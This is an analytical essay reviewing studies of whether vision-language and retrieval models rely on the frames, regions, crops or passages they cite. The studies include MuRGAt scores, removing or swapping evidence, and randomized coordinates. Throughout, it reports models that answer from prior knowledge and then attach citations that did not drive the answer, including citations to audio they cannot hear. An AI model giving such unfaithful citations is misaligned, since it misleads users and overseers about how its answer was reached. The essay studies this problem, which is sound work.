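In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured how easily citations to text passages move. They pasted four consecutive words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the model again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage, although the passage first cited was still there. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but they used a different model and counted only answers in which the pasted words reappeared. Three models trained with rewards for correct answers did about as badly as the model they started from.

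### The missing premise

Someone who trusts a response because its citations are accurate is relying on an argument like this:

1. The cited frames and regions show what the response describes.
2. The model's answer depended on those frames and regions.
3. The answer follows from what they show.
4. So the model reached its answer by sound reasoning, which can be trusted.

A grounding score measures whether the cited regions, frames or segments show what the response describes, though graders can make mistakes. A judge that reads the reasoning can check whether the answer follows from it. Neither checks whether the answer depended on the cited evidence, so passing both doesn't show that the answer was based on it.

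The gap does harm only when the guess is wrong, as in a video where the cook adds peppers after the onions. A model that used the frames should answer "peppers", while one that guessed will still answer "tomatoes". Perfect citations on a hundred videos where the cook adds tomatoes would not have shown which kind of model it was.

### Equal accuracy, unequal grounding

Wan and colleagues used MuRGAt, which multiplies citation quality by coverage, to score models on 100 questions from each of two video benchmarks. The table shows two Gemini models on Video-MMMU. In the last two rows, the model answered without citations and added them in a separate pass:

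| Model and method | Coverage (%) | Citation quality | MuRGAt score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, citing as it answers | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, citing as it answers | 88.2 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, citing afterwards | 68.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, citing afterwards | 87.9 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 86.8 |

When Pro and Flash cited as they answered, they were equally accurate, but Pro scored 15 points lower on grounding. Pro's citations were slightly better than Flash's, and it lost points because it left more than a third of its checkable sentences uncited. If it had cited as large a share of them as Flash did, it would have scored about 59. The comparison shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the grounding score. Wan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that stronger models often answer from knowledge acquired in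 training and invent the supporting citations, but the components of the score don't support that or show that Pro relied less on the video.

Other evidence makes it plausible that models answer many of these questions from prior knowledge. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the text of the questions and the answer options. Gemini-3.1-Pro still answered 61.1% of Video-MMMU correctly, compared with 9.8% for random choice. A model that can guess an answer may still use the video when it has one, so this result shows only that many correct answers on the benchmark could come from guessing.

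The automated scores may also be too high on this benchmark. The human annotators gave Gemini-3-Pro's citations 24.8 on ten other questions, far below the automated 67.3. On WorldSense, the other benchmark, the two scores were close, at 61.6 and 64.9.

Citations added after a model has answered can't have influenced the answer, though the cited segments may have, since the model had the video all along. Gemini-3-Pro nevertheless scored higher on WorldSense this way, at 65.2 compared with 51.7 when it cited as it answered. On Video-MMMU, where answers need more reasoning, citation quality dropped by 17 to 24 points for the three Gemini models tested. Wan and colleagues found that the models tended to tie abstract steps of reasoning to arbitrary segments. No moment in the video shows a step such as "so the price must be above the marginal cost", but a model told to add citations may cite one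 anyway.

The clearest cases of citation without use come from models that can't process sound but still cited the audio in up to 31.6% of their references. Such a citation can even be correct. If a model reads a caption and cites the audio for the same words, the speaker may well be saying them at that moment. In the paper's main comparison of models, one of these models, Qwen3-VL-Instruct, got the highest WorldSense score, 69.4, when it added citations after answering, although it answered only half of the questions correctly.

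Requiring a model to cite evidence can improve its answers even when the citations are bad. Qwen3-VL-Thinking's accuracy on Video-MMMU rose from 51% to 60% when it had to cite, but its citation quality was only 15.1. Some of that gain could be due to chance, but accurate citations can't explain much of it.

### Does grounding predict performance on new data?

In a March 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues report that models with better-supported reasoning steps cope better with unfamiliar data, which is the best argument for treating grounding as evidence of more than correct citation. They tested eight models on three tasks: questions about short video clips (STAR), navigation through buildings (R2R) and household instructions (TEACh). Each model wrote out its reasoning, and a set of detectors, trackers and action recognisers checked the visual claims in each step. The step grounding rate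 is the average share of claims that passed. The researchers then tested the same models on unfamiliar actions and objects, unseen houses and new recipes.

Two annotators checked 120 steps and agreed with the automatic labels on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. This agreement is respectable, but 120 steps is a small sample for a system that handles three very different tasks.

Across the 24 combinations of model and task, the grounding rate correlated at 0.83 with how well performance held up on the unfamiliar data. Among the five models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.78, and after adjusting for accuracy on the familiar data it was 0.68. Rahman and colleagues conclude that grounding is a separate capability, not just a sign of a stronger model.

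The paper's own results make that hard to establish, because accuracy and the grounding rate rank the eight models in exactly the same order on all three tasks. On STAR, the published figures for the two correlate at 0.99, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. The paper also claims that whenever two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with better grounding lost less on unfamiliar data. InternVL2-7B and Video-LLaVA are a counterexample. Their accuracies are within one point of each other on every task, and InternVL2-7B always has the higher grounding rate, but it lost slightly more each time.

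A correlation across eight models can't show that better grounding causes better performance on new data. GPT-4o differs from a model with 151 million parameters in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could improve both.

To test more directly whether the answers depended on the videos, the researchers altered the videos by moving objects, hiding them or reordering frames. The grounding rate fell by 18.2 points, compared with 3.1 when they reworded the question. They interpret this as evidence that the models depend on what they see, but the rate also falls when a model ignores the change. If the researchers hide the red bowl and the model still describes it, the description no longer fits the video. A model that used the video would have stopped mentioning the bowl, and its rate could have stayed the same.

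### Taking the evidence away

One can test directly whether a model used the evidence by changing it, running the model again and comparing the answers. The crudest version of this test removes the whole image or video. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 this way on six benchmarks. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and they often described the missing images in detail. The paper found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones the models wrote when they had an image, so reading a model's reasoning can't replace the test.

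The result depends heavily on the questions. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested ten models on everyday recordings, with questions that people had written so as not to give away the answer. On questions that the video settled, accuracy was 83% to 98% with the video and 24% to 42% without it. Current models clearly do use video when they have to, but neither study tests whether a model used the particular place it cited.

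Hiding only the cited region tests whether the answer depended on it. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) hid the regions a model attended to most, and accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Hiding random regions of the same total size lowered it to 77.7%. The random regions are an essential control because hiding any part of an image can lower accuracy somewhat.

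Khan and Bhuyan's study shows how misleading the results can be without a control. In one version of their test, they pasted words into passages that the model had already cited for something else, and it cited those passages again 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited them 100% of the time with nothing pasted in, so the high rate was not evidence that the pasted words had caused the citations.

In the cooking video, hiding frames 21 to 27 would tell us little if the model still answered "tomatoes". It might be guessing, or the tomatoes might be visible in the pan in frame 30. Replacing the frames is more informative because it creates a different correct answer:

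| Change to the video | New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hide frames 21 to 27 | Tomatoes | A guess, or evidence from other frames |
| Show peppers going in during frames 21 to 27 | Peppers | The model used the cited frames |
| The same | Tomatoes | It relied on something else |
| Show peppers from frame 21 to the end | Tomatoes | Probably a guess, or a clue from before frame 21 |

Even if the model answers "peppers", that shows only that it uses those frames when they conflict with its expectations. With the original video, it might have answered from its expectations alone.

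### Replacing crops and coordinates

Some models request and receive enlarged crops of an image as they reason. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced these crops with crops of the wrong place. Accuracy on V\* fell by only 1.0 and 1.6 points in the two models tested. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The models therefore seem to have relied much more on their own text than on the crops. But they still had the whole image, and the text they wrote after receiving the original crop may have described what it showed.

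Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the problem with the text by swapping the crops while the model was still reasoning. Accuracy on V\* barely changed for two of their six models, DeepEyes and Thyme, but dropped sharply for others, from 87.8% to 23.6% in Mini-o3's case. Mini-o3's drop is weaker evidence that it used the crops than it looks, because the model often identified the crop as wrong and kept requesting new ones, until 85% of its runs reached the limit on requests. Forcing the models to answer at that point recovered some of the lost accuracy but left it well below normal.

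In a finer test from the same study, the researchers stopped a model immediately after a crop and measured how strongly it favoured the correct option, once with the real crop and once with a wrong one. The preceding text was identical, so any difference came from the crop. In 35% to 73% of runs on V\*, depending on the model, either no crop made a noticeable difference or the model was already almost certain before the first one. In about 58% of these runs, the reasoning before the first crop had already committed to the final answer, compared with 28% of the runs that used crops well.

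This test comes close to directly measuring evidence added after the answer. Still, a model that was certain before it zoomed in may have found the right region in the full image, in which case it needed the region but not the crop. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

Written coordinates most closely resemble the citations that Argos checks. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it, then let the model continue from the altered text. They explain that editing a finished response is too weak a test, because if the response already says "therefore A is to the left of B", changing the coordinates of A and B leaves that conclusion in place.

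Accuracy changed by less than one point for all four existing open models on two tests of spatial reasoning and on V\*. On counting questions, two of the four lost about 3 points. The researchers suggest that coordinates help when words can't distinguish the objects. "The red bowl" identifies a bowl without coordinates, but when a model counts identical cups, a list of points records which ones it has already counted.

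They also trained models on examples with some or all of the coordinates randomised. The more they randomised, the less the model relied on its coordinates, but accuracy stayed about the same except on counting. The experiment bears on Rahman and colleagues' claim because it changes little besides grounding. The results give no sign that better grounding leads to better answers on most tasks, although the experiment used still images and didn't test unfamiliar data in the same way.

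Replacing the cited coordinates with random ones leaves the image unchanged. A model may find the onions, use them to answer and write (412, 305) only to report where they were. Changing the coordinates would then have no effect on the answer, even though the cited region determined it. A full test of a point citation would need to change both the coordinates and the pixels in the cited region.

### Evidence a model can use

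Models can use locations that someone else supplies. *EgoSPARK* (2026) gave two models human-verified times for key events in a video, and their accuracy rose. Moving the same intervals to other times lowered accuracy. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), which separates finding regions from reasoning about them, accurate boxes improved results, while random boxes made them worse. The weak effects in other systems are therefore not inevitable.

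*Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026) tests whether the cited evidence is sufficient by giving an independent model only the cited clips and requiring it to recover the correct answer. This is stricter than checking one description at a time, but it still measures only whether the clips support the answer. If the second model answers "tomatoes" from frames 21 to 27, those frames contain the answer, but the first model may not have used them.

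A system could guarantee that it uses the cited frames by returning that second answer, which would come from a model given only the question and those frames. That model could still guess from the question, and the model choosing the frames could pick ones that fit its own guess, so it would still be worth replacing the tomatoes with peppers.
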